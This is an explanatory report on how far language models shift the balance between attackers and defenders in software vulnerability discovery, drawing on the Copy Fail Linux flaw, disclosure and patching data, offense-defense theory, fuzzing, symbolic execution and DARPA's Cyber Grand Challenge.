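# How much language models shift the balance between attackers and defenders in finding software vulnerabilities

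## What it means for the balance between attack and defense to shift

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone break its security, for example by reading private data or taking control of the machine. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do harm. Software makers and the researchers who help them look for vulnerabilities to fix, while criminals and state hackers look for the same ones to exploit. For a long time, both groups relied on skilled people and on automatic tools such as fuzzers and symbolic execution. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that make the program follow a chosen path.

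Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have added another way to find flaws. A model can read a program and guess where it might fail. As part of an agent, which combines a model with software that lets it run tools and act over many steps, it can also test the guess. Attackers and defenders both now use these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. It also describes Big Sleep, a Google agent that helped to find a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. Which group gains more depends on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

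### Two paths from one mistake

In late April 2026 the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. According to The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw*, Theori traced it to three changes to the Linux code, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each change was unremarkable alone, but together they let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Programmers had introduced the flaw unknowingly, and nobody recognized the danger for nearly a decade.

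A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know of it or no patch (corrected code) exists. Whoever finds one can use it in an attack or help get it fixed.

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, found Copy Fail with the firm's AI code-analysis tool and reported it to the Linux security team on 23 March, according to the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine. People outside the software maker find many publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected about 177,000 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026 and looked up who had found them. Individual researchers accounted for 52.6%, other organizations for 16.5% and the software maker's own staff for 4.0%; for the rest, no source named a finder. Outside researchers report to the maker directly, through a bug bounty program that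 pays for valid reports, or through a coordinating body. They commonly give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish details.

The maker then has to triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. Language models have added to this work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a model can write a plausible but wrong report in seconds, and an expert then spends hours or even days reviewing it.

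Copy Fail passed triage quickly, and the Linux developers committed a fix on 1 April, nine days after the report. On 22 April they assigned the flaw a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability. An authorized issuer, often the software maker itself, reserves the number, publishes the record when the flaw becomes public, and can later reject it as invalid or a duplicate. Most vulnerability counts include only published CVEs, so they leave out flaws that makers know about but have not yet disclosed.

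Theori disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April and published a working exploit so that defenders could test their own systems. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a patch, but not every system has installed it. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. For Copy Fail, the gap was long even for the most careful administrators. Most people install Linux as a distribution, a packaged version such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity body, warned in its advisory *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that no distribution had yet shipped the fix. Patches began to reach users on 30 April, 29 days after the Linux developers had written the fix. Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw a zero-day, which was a fair description for Ubuntu users with no patch to install, but no longer true for the Linux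 developers, who had fixed it four weeks earlier.

An attacker who finds a zero-day keeps it secret, builds an exploit, and uses or sells it. Attackers who haven't found one can also wait for defenders to disclose and patch a vulnerability, because the disclosure and the patch both reveal where the mistake was. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who monitor patches, build exploits from the public information, and target unpatched systems. Mosk cites Bilge and Dumitras (2012), who found that attacks on a vulnerability can increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure.

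With Copy Fail this took two days. On 1 May CISA, the US cyber defense agency, added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2026) confirmed active exploitation on 5 May. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation in real attacks, and a clear action that system owners can take. Exploitation includes failed attacks, even against decoy machines, but not scanning for vulnerable systems or publishing or testing an exploit for research. This distinction matters for Copy Fail because the law firm Mishcon de Reya summarized the public reports as limited exploitation alongside widespread testing of the public exploit. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a second, larger KEV catalog. Both catalogs record when an attack became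 known, which may be well after it began.

On both paths, a vulnerability is over when the last machine running the old code is patched or retired. Guo and colleagues note that many older systems never reach that point.

### What counts as a shift

Language models shift the balance between attackers and defenders toward the side that gains more from them. A side's gain is how much more it can achieve with the same money and time than it could without the models, measured in successful attacks for attackers and prevented attacks for defenders.

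The shift is measured against a world without language models that still has fuzzers and skilled people, so a flaw that a model finds doesn't count if a fuzzer would have found it the same week. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers use stand-ins. Mosk used Project Glasswing, a program through which the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. The study compares 13 large US firms in the program with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The Chinese firms had weaker models of their own, so the study estimates the advantage of a stronger model over weaker ones and doesn't show how much any model adds over none.

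Harm can increase even if the balance between attack and defense doesn't shift. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) applies a fourfold AI speed-up to both attack and defense. In that model, the distribution of the backlog of open flaws stays the same, but successful exploits become more frequent.

Flaws found are the easiest thing to count, and the count cannot measure a shift alone. A flaw that a defender finds helps only once the fix is on the machine; a flaw that an attacker finds harms only once someone uses it. A little algebra makes the point. Let L be the loss from an attack on every system that has a certain flaw, and q the probability that attackers would have found and used the flaw if the defender had missed it. Now the defender finds it and publishes a fix. A share f of the systems install the fix in time, and attackers, who can read the disclosure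 too, use the flaw against the remaining systems with probability d. On average the defender's find saves

L × [q − d × (1 − f)].

As an example with invented numbers, if q and d are both 1% and half the systems install the fix, each find saves 0.5% of L, and a hundred such finds save half of L. If q and d are both 60% and 90% of systems install the fix, a single find saves 54% of L, more than the hundred combined. If disclosure raises d to 3% for flaws of the first kind, each find leaves users worse off. The low values are realistic for an ordinary flaw. In Mosk's data, attackers had exploited only about 1% of vulnerabilities two to three months after publication.

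In Mosk's main result, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, while the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but that share falls whenever disclosures rise and the number of attacks stays the same. Mosk reads the pattern as consistent with defenders reaching flaws that attackers had not yet found. That is plausible, but it is early to judge, because the data end in October 2026 and cannot capture flaws that attackers would have used later.

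### One flaw against all flaws

A common argument is that attackers have the easier job whatever the tools, because they need only one flaw while defenders must fix them all. This argument is central to Guo and colleagues' case that AI will favor attackers in the short term. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 87%. If defenders fix half the flaws, it is still 64%, and if they fix 90, it is 18%. On this view, defenders can double or triple their rate of discovery and gain little protection until they have fixed nearly all the flaws.

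Guo and colleagues add that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again, but a defender who ships a bad patch breaks working systems, and one who misses an intrusion may suffer catastrophic damage. Attackers can therefore start using an unreliable tool sooner. Over the longer run, Guo and colleagues expect the advantage to drift toward defenders, as repeated searching leaves fewer flaws to find and AI makes it easier to prove code correct.

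The counter-argument is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Guo and colleagues themselves divide an attack into seven steps, which are scouting the target, preparing a weapon, delivery, exploitation, installation, remote control, and theft or damage. A defender who notices any one of them can stop the rest. If an attacker has a 90% chance of going unnoticed at each step, the chance of getting through all seven is 48%, and at 80% per step it is 21%. These figures are only illustrations, because real steps are not independent. Copy Fail, for example, works only for someone who already has an account on the machine, so an outside attacker first needs a stolen password or a second flaw.

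The strength of the counter-argument depends on whether models can carry out the whole sequence and whether anyone is watching. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks because they lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to Mosk, it completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. The test networks had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could succeed when someone is watching.

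Many real networks also have nobody monitoring them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge" organizations, which are under-resourced, run old systems, face stronger attackers and cannot adopt AI defenses. For them the one-flaw argument is nearly true. The balance could shift toward attackers for these organizations and toward defenders for a large software company with its own monitoring team.

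### Who gets the models

Bengio and colleagues regard the net effect on the balance as uncertain, since the ability that lets attackers find vulnerabilities quickly also lets defenders find and patch them first. They think the effect depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. In one of their examples, defenders are at a disadvantage because operators in critical sectors need proof that an AI tool is reliable, and there is no standard method of quality assurance. Attackers can use the tools without one.

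Project Glasswing limited access in a way that gave large US software makers a head start and left out the independent researchers who find about half of all disclosed flaws. Access limits also don't last long. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can run capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, where no developer can monitor them. The UK AI Security Institute judged two leading Chinese models to be about as good at cyber tasks as US models from four to seven months earlier, which gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Defenders' actions in those months therefore matter a great deal, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says they must adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries.

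### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each covers a different part of the two paths. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for caution about two of them. Laboratory test scores can be too high if a model saw the answers in training, or too low if the testers failed to draw out its full ability. A rise in recorded attacks may come from AI or from better detection.

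| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which quantities decide who gains, such as how often both sides find the same flaw | Gives conditions, not sizes |
| Contests | How automatic systems compare under one clock and one set of rules | Organizers plant many of the flaws |
| Laboratory tests | How often a given model finds, exploits or repairs known flaws | Mostly isolated skills, with no defender present |
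| Campaigns on real software | How many new flaws turn up in code that people use, and at what cost | Nearly all results come from defenders and model makers |
| Patch data | How long systems stay open after a fix exists | Covers only the systems that someone measures |
| Attack data | Which flaws attackers use, and how soon | Misses undetected attacks and rarely reveals whether AI helped |
| Prices | How scarce working exploits are, judged by what buyers will pay | Public figures are often offers, not completed sales |

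## What theory predicts when both sides find flaws faster

How much a defender gains by finding a flaw depends on whether an attacker would have found it anyway. Security researchers argued about this for about twenty years before language models could find flaws in real software, starting with whether looking for flaws makes anyone safer.

### Whether finding flaws helps at all

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw and must choose between reporting it and keeping quiet. A report leads to a patch, but it also leads to attacks on everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case users suffer a period of secret attacks, at a cost of C_priv, followed by the same public attacks once somebody notices. If p is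 the probability that an attacker finds the flaw independently, reporting it reduces the expected harm only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a fifth as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 83%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage than public ones, because few attackers know of the flaw and somebody soon notices if they use it heavily.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that programs run out of flaws. If searching shrinks the pool, new finds should become rarer, and an attacker would have had a fair chance of finding any given flaw. If finds keep coming at a steady rate, the pool is so large that p is close to zero. Rescorla took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government database and grouped them by the year in which the first affected software version came out. Of the groups from 1997 through 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant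 decline in the rate of discovery. Combining all the data, which Rescorla warned would exaggerate any decline, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years.

Ozment and Schechter replied with cleaner data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). The government database often listed only recent versions as vulnerable, which made old flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead read the old source code of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, to find out when each of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years had entered it. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

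The two papers disagree about whether the pool shrinks, but they give similar estimates of how fast it could. Half of the original OpenBSD flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, about the same as Rescorla's best case. OpenBSD is also a favorable example, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the drop may reflect people losing interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) support this possibility in *Software Security Economics*, where they found that the number of people working on security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. However, Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable with age. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer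 code than earlier ones did, so new code can refill the pool.

### Sparse or dense

In 2014 the security researcher Dan Geer framed the same disagreement as whether flaws are sparse or dense, and the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the question that year. If flaws are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces what attackers could find. If they are dense, another fix changes almost nothing, and defenders should spend the money on limiting the damage from attacks. Geer proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and publish them all, which would make sense only if flaws are sparse.

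Flaws in OpenBSD appear to be sparse. Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end of the study. That leaves roughly 40 in about ten million lines of code, few enough that a determined team could hope to find them all.

But an estimate like this covers only the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. Copy Fail sat in Linux, one of the most closely studied programs in the world, for nearly a decade. A program can have few flaws left that one method can find and many that another can. The growing effort needed for each new find by fuzzing is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws other methods could find. Language models affect the pool of findable flaws in two opposite ways. They search faster, which empties the pool sooner. At ten times the search effort, a half-life of 2.5 years would shrink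 to three months. They may also find flaws that earlier methods missed, which makes the pool larger than it seemed. A rush of new finds early on is consistent with either effect. The difference shows later, in whether repeated searches with the same model keep finding serious flaws.

### A model in which both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. They measured an attacker's success by the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with. They assumed that the flaws one side finds don't depend on which flaws the other finds, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until there are none left to find.

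Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds each one with probability d. The attacker finds N × a flaws on average, and the defender misses a share 1 − d of them, so the attacker alone holds

N × a × (1 − d).

The table gives an illustration with invented numbers for a system with 1,000 flaws.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws only the attacker holds |
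|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 10% | 20% | 80 |
| 50% | 80% | 100 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The defender finds more flaws than the attacker in every row, yet more searching by both sides helps the attacker until somewhere past the second row. When both search little, they rarely find the same flaw, so nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day. As both search more, the defender eventually finds almost every flaw, leaving few that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If the two sides are equally good (a = d), the attacker's zero-days peak at 250 out of 1,000 flaws, when each side finds half.

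The turning point comes earlier when the defender is stronger. In all four rows, the defender's chance of missing a flaw is roughly the square of the attacker's, as it would be if the defender made two independent searches for each one the attacker made. With exactly that advantage, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds peaks at about 148, when the attacker finds a third of all the flaws.

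The defender wins in the last row by the count of zero-days, but an attacker who needs only one flaw still has nine to choose from. The attacker's chance of holding at least one stays above 99.9%, and it falls below 10% only if the defender finds about 99.99% of the flaws. The one-flaw argument therefore holds long after the number of zero-days starts to fall, unless the defender can also stop attacks at later steps.

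The calculation leaves out the order of discovery. An attacker who finds a flaw a year before the defender has a year to use it, but the formula counts that flaw as harmless. It also leaves out new code, which matters because Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Finally, it assumes a flaw is gone once the defender finds it, although somebody must write a patch and everyone must install it. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked some variations, including diminishing returns to effort, and still got the same rise and fall. Nobody knows N, so the model can't be used to predict when the turning point will come.

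### How often two people find the same flaw

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model. In a critique of statistical models of vulnerability discovery, Ozment singled it out as a shortcoming. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the attacker keeps fewer for the same amount of searching. Researchers call a second, independent discovery of the same flaw a rediscovery, and three studies tried to measure how often it happens.

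Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders for 182 flaws. Using public reports and emails with the finders, Ozment confirmed that 14 of these flaws each had two or three independent finders. The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher, because Microsoft credited a second finder only if they reported the flaw before the patch came out, and it usually wrote the patch in less than three months.

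*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND, examined data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after its discovery, according to RAND's announcement as quoted by the security firm Flashpoint.

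In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. Google's automatic testing system could be one of the two, but repeated reports by the same person did not count. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%.

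| Study | Flaws | What counts as a rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | A second independent report before the patch | 7.7% |
| RAND | More than 200 behind private exploits | Someone else finds the flaw and it becomes public | 5.7% per year |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 in four widely used products | Reports from two different parties | 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

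The studies reach different results mainly because they covered different flaws. RAND's came from specialists who wanted exploits that would keep working, and so had good reason to prefer flaws that others overlook. The flaws in *Taking Stock* came from popular products, where many people search the same code, often for a reward. What counts as a match also matters, because nobody records the rediscovery of one of RAND's flaws if the second attacker keeps it secret.

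The rates also cover different time periods. Only RAND's is yearly, and it implies that an outsider would disclose about 1.5% of secret flaws during the usual 90-day disclosure period. For Android and Chrome, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so someone else found at least 13% of Android flaws in that month. RAND's rate is the better guide to flaws that skilled attackers hoard, and the higher rates suit flaws that many people are looking for at once.

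The Microsoft result, which Ozment took as a refutation of Rescorla, does refute the idea that rediscovery is negligible, but the rates are still too low to meet Rescorla's condition easily. With p at 12.7%, a report reduces harm only if secret attacks do more than about seven times as much damage as public ones. The case for reporting is stronger for software that stays in use for a long time. If RAND's rate continued for ten years, p would be about 44%, and secret attacks would need to do only 1.3 times as much damage. Some rediscoverers are defenders, which makes the true p lower. Faster patching favors reporting because it reduces C_pub, which is why Rescorla recommended it.

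### When both sides use the same models

All these rates come from before language models could find flaws in real software, when thousands of people searched with their own habits and tools. Even then, some researchers thought that people's finds overlapped more than the theory allowed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list discussion of Rescorla's paper, Simon (2004) wrote that long experience suggested the bugs one person finds are correlated with those others are likely to find. Rescorla replied that people with similar training don't necessarily find the same bugs. Ozment listed the use of similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery, and language models make searchers' tools much more similar, because a few models now do a large share of the searching.

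Let r be the chance that the defender has also found a flaw that the attacker has found. The attacker then holds N × a × (1 − r) flaws that the defender has not found. If the two sides find flaws independently, r equals d, and the attacker holds 80 such flaws in the second row of the first table. If similar models raise r to 60%, that number falls to 40, and at 90% it falls to 10. The defender gains because more of its finds match the attacker's, even though it finds no more flaws in total.

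In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, and that this could cancel the attackers' early advantage from extra searching. They judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous and suggested that data on the overlap between automated tools could help settle it. To measure the overlap properly, researchers would run several models on the same code, several times each, and count how many real flaws two runs have in common. A rougher indicator is the share of model-found flaws that turn out to have a fix before anyone reports them.

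Even if attackers and defenders use the same model, the overlap between the flaws they find could be modest. A model's findings vary from run to run and depend on which files it reads and which tools it has. Attackers can also choose a different model or concentrate on code that defenders have neglected. An attacker who knows that defenders have searched a program with a certain model has an incentive to look for flaws that model misses.

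Overlap also makes delay more dangerous. If an attacker's model is likely to find whatever the defender's model has just found, a flaw that waits 90 days for a patch is at much greater risk than RAND's 1.5% suggests. In the formula from the first section, overlap raises q, the chance that attackers would have used the flaw anyway, so each find is more valuable if the fix reaches users in time.

### Organizations that fall behind

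Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on a condition they call local defense superiority, which here means that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. This is nearly true for a company that writes its own software and can update it within hours, but false for an organization that installs other people's patches late or not at all.

If an organization installs only a share f of the available fixes, the attacker can use N × a × (1 − d × f) flaws against it. With f at one half, the four rows of the first table give about 48, 90, 300 and 455 usable flaws instead of 45, 80, 100 and 9. As both sides search harder, an organization that installs every fix eventually becomes much safer, while one that installs half ends up with almost ten times as many usable flaws as it started with. The model understates the danger of leaving fixes uninstalled, because attackers can also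 study published patches to locate the flaws.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make this argument about "trailing-edge" organizations, which are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Large companies can be slow too. In 2017 attackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that already had a public fix, which Equifax had failed to install on one old application. An audit years earlier had found eight serious weaknesses in how the company handled patches, and Equifax had not corrected them.

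Murphy and Stone argue that most such organizations have survived because there were too few attackers to reach them. An attack took hours of skilled work, so criminals went where they expected to earn the most. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of earning $100,000, which gives it an expected value of $5,000. It isn't worth $10,000 of an expert's time, but it is worth $1,000 of computing and supervision. When the cost falls that far, a huge number of neglected organizations become worth attacking, even if nobody finds any new flaws. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people carry out attacks, and to remove some of the personal habits and reused code that help investigators identify attackers.

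Their paper raises the objection that attackers may be holding back to avoid provoking a government response, regardless of what an attack costs. They answer that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people can attack, and that attackers misjudge the damage anyway. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

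A stronger objection is that slow organizations don't have to do all the defending themselves. They buy most of their software from companies that can afford to search it thoroughly, and many products now update automatically. If software makers remove flaws before release or install fixes automatically, even a badly run business benefits, and f rises without any effort on its part. Murphy and Stone accept that customers of firms such as Apple and Google get some protection this way, but note that these customers also run much software and infrastructure that those firms don't maintain. Their argument is therefore strongest for old or custom-built systems and for software that people have to update by hand, as at Equifax, and weaker for a small office that uses only cloud services and phones.

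Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change. This doesn't show whether Murphy and Stone are right, because they predict more victims, and attackers could reach many more victims with the flaws they already use.

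## What fuzzers, symbolic execution and the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge could find

Before language models, fuzzers did most of the automatic searching for flaws. Symbolic execution is much slower and mainly served to reach code that fuzzers could not.

### How a fuzzer works

The first fuzzers generated their inputs purely at random. This finds many bugs, but most programs reject malformed input almost at once, so random data seldom gets far into the code. Newer fuzzers deal with this by using coverage, a record of which parts of the code an input has run. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the two most popular coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, which work in roughly the same way:

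1. A person connects the fuzzer to the code under test, often by writing a short program called a fuzz target, and usually supplies some valid sample inputs.
2. The fuzzer picks a sample and changes it at random, for example by flipping bits or deleting bytes.
3. It runs the program on the changed input. Extra instructions in the program record which branches of the code the run took.
4. If the input reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the samples. If not, the fuzzer usually discards it.
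5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine. Otherwise it goes back to step 2, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

Keeping useful inputs can greatly reduce the time a fuzzer spends guessing. Suppose a program goes no further unless its input contains one particular 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. At 1,000 runs a second, blind guessing takes about 50 days on average. If the program then checks for a second such number, blind guessing takes about 580 million years, because both guesses have to be right in the same run. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the input that passed the first check and only has to guess the second number, so it needs about 100 days in total.

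A fuzzer has no specification of what the program should do with a random input, so it relies on visible failures that are wrong for any input, such as crashes. Fuzzing therefore suits memory-safety flaws, which are errors in handling memory, such as writing past the end of a buffer, that can crash the program. But a program that reads one byte too far often carries on with the wrong data, so developers usually add sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program at the first illegal use of memory.

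Relying on crashes also makes triage easier. Each report comes with an input that makes the program fail, so a maintainer can reproduce the bug, which is rarely possible with a plausible but wrong report from a language model. The maintainer still has to decide whether the crash matters for security, though most crashes do not.

### What fuzzing has found

The largest public record comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in December 2016 to run fuzzers continuously on open-source software. In its first five months, it found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). The latest count on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, from May 2025, is over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. About a quarter of the bugs were vulnerabilities in both counts.

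The index Ecosyste.ms gives an earlier count of 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. OSS-Fuzz found about 125 vulnerabilities a month in its first 80 months and about 140 a month in the next 21. The later rate averages one new vulnerability per project every seven months. These rates are approximate because the totals are rounded, and the later period includes some use of language models. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google began using models to write fuzz targets in August 2023, and that these targets extended fuzzing to more than 370,000 new lines of code in 272 projects.

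These results took a great deal of computing. Böhme and Falk cite Google's figures of about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects, found on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. If all those machines ran throughout, each bug took an average of three to four machine-years.

Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, analyzed 23,907 bugs found by the service and reported that they were often caught and patched quickly. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that fuzzers turned up bugs more often in C++ and Rust projects than in others, but that only a small share of the bugs in Rust and Python were vulnerabilities. Both languages prevent most memory errors by design, so a crash in either is less likely to be a vulnerability.

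### Solving for the input instead of guessing it

Symbolic execution uses a program's code to work out which input will cause a failure, instead of guessing. *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, by Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, gives the example of a program that reads a number x, adds 3, and fails if the result is 13. Symbolic execution takes the condition x + 3 = 13 from the code and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returns x = 10.

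*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) applied the method to whole programs with a tool of the same name. When the code branches on an unknown value, the tool follows both sides and adds the matching condition to each path. Before each dangerous operation, such as a read from memory, it uses the solver to check whether any input allowed on that path would cause an error. If so, the solver produces one, and a developer can run the ordinary program on it to confirm the bug.

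Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on 452 programs totaling more than 430,000 lines of code and found 56 serious bugs. Ten were in Coreutils, the basic commands on millions of Unix systems, and three of those had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. The developers confirmed and fixed all ten within two days. Cadar and colleagues described only one of the 56 bugs as a security vulnerability, and the programs averaged fewer than 1,000 lines.

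Program size limits symbolic execution because the number of paths can double at every branch that depends on the input. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short program that checks each of 100 characters for the letter B. Each check splits every path in two, which gives up to 2^100 paths. This growth, called path explosion, is a problem even in simple programs. KLEE was tracking an average of more than 51,000 paths at once at the peak of its runs on the Coreutils commands.

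Microsoft's tool SAGE follows one path at a time. It starts with a valid file, records every condition along the path that the file takes through the program, and then reverses the conditions one by one. For each reversal, it uses the solver to look for a file that would make the program take the other branch. In one run on a large Office application, SAGE derived 25,958 such conditions from a 47-kilobyte file, and 2,980 of them led to new test files. The run took about an hour, or 1.2 seconds per test, while a fuzzer could have run hundreds of tests or more per second.

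Although its tests were slower, SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7, Bounimova and colleagues report. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other tools had generally missed these bugs. The competing fuzzers changed inputs at random without using coverage, though, so SAGE's share might be smaller against today's fuzzers. SAGE also found much the same kind of flaw as they did. Most of the security bugs that Godefroid, Levin and Molnar discuss in *SAGE* (2012) are buffer overflows.

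### Combining the two

A fuzzer quickly explores code that accepts many different values, such as a person's name, but stalls at a check for one exact value. Symbolic execution can use a solver to find that value, but the code beyond the check has too many paths for it to explore them all. Stephens and colleagues combined the two in Driller, which runs the fuzzer AFL until it stops reaching new code, then traces AFL's inputs with symbolic execution. Each trace follows one known path, which keeps the number of paths manageable. The solver produces inputs only for branches that AFL has not reached, and AFL starts again from those inputs.

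Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic systems. They ran each method for up to 24 hours per program.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution, run separately | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

Fuzzing alone caused most of the crashes. It got stuck on 41 of the 58 programs that it failed to crash, and the solver helped it get further in only 13 of those. In those 13, however, AFL on its own had reached only about 28% of the code transitions that Driller eventually found. The solver's inputs added 15%, and further fuzzing from those inputs added the other 57%. Nine of the 13 programs then crashed.

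Driller found flaws in 77 of the 126 programs, as many as the top-scoring team in the qualifying round. Stephens and colleagues caution that they could refine Driller over time, while the team worked under the pressure of a live contest. Neither result is close to a complete search, since every program had a flaw and Driller found none in the other 49.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 to learn whether machines could find, prove and patch vulnerabilities with no human help. A machine that does all three is called a cyber reasoning system. The contest began with more than 100 teams, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and DARPA (2015) announced the seven finalists in July 2015.

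The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or about six minutes per round. The organizers wrote the software for the contest and hid the flaws in it. The programs were small and ran on an isolated network, on a simplified operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request from a program, compared with more than 300 in Linux.

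Each team ran its own copy of the same programs, defended it, and attacked its rivals' copies. DARPA scored the teams on how well they protected their machines, found flaws and kept the software working. For each program in each round, the rules multiplied three numbers:

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a team's patch broke the program or slowed it down.
- Security was 2 if no rival exploited the team's copy, and 1 if any rival did.
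- Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals whose copies the team exploited.

A team that patched perfectly and exploited all six rivals scored 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. A team that did nothing and escaped attack scored 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. A team that exploited all six rivals and escaped attack, but whose patch cut availability in half, also scored 2, so a careless patch could cancel the gain from successful attacks.

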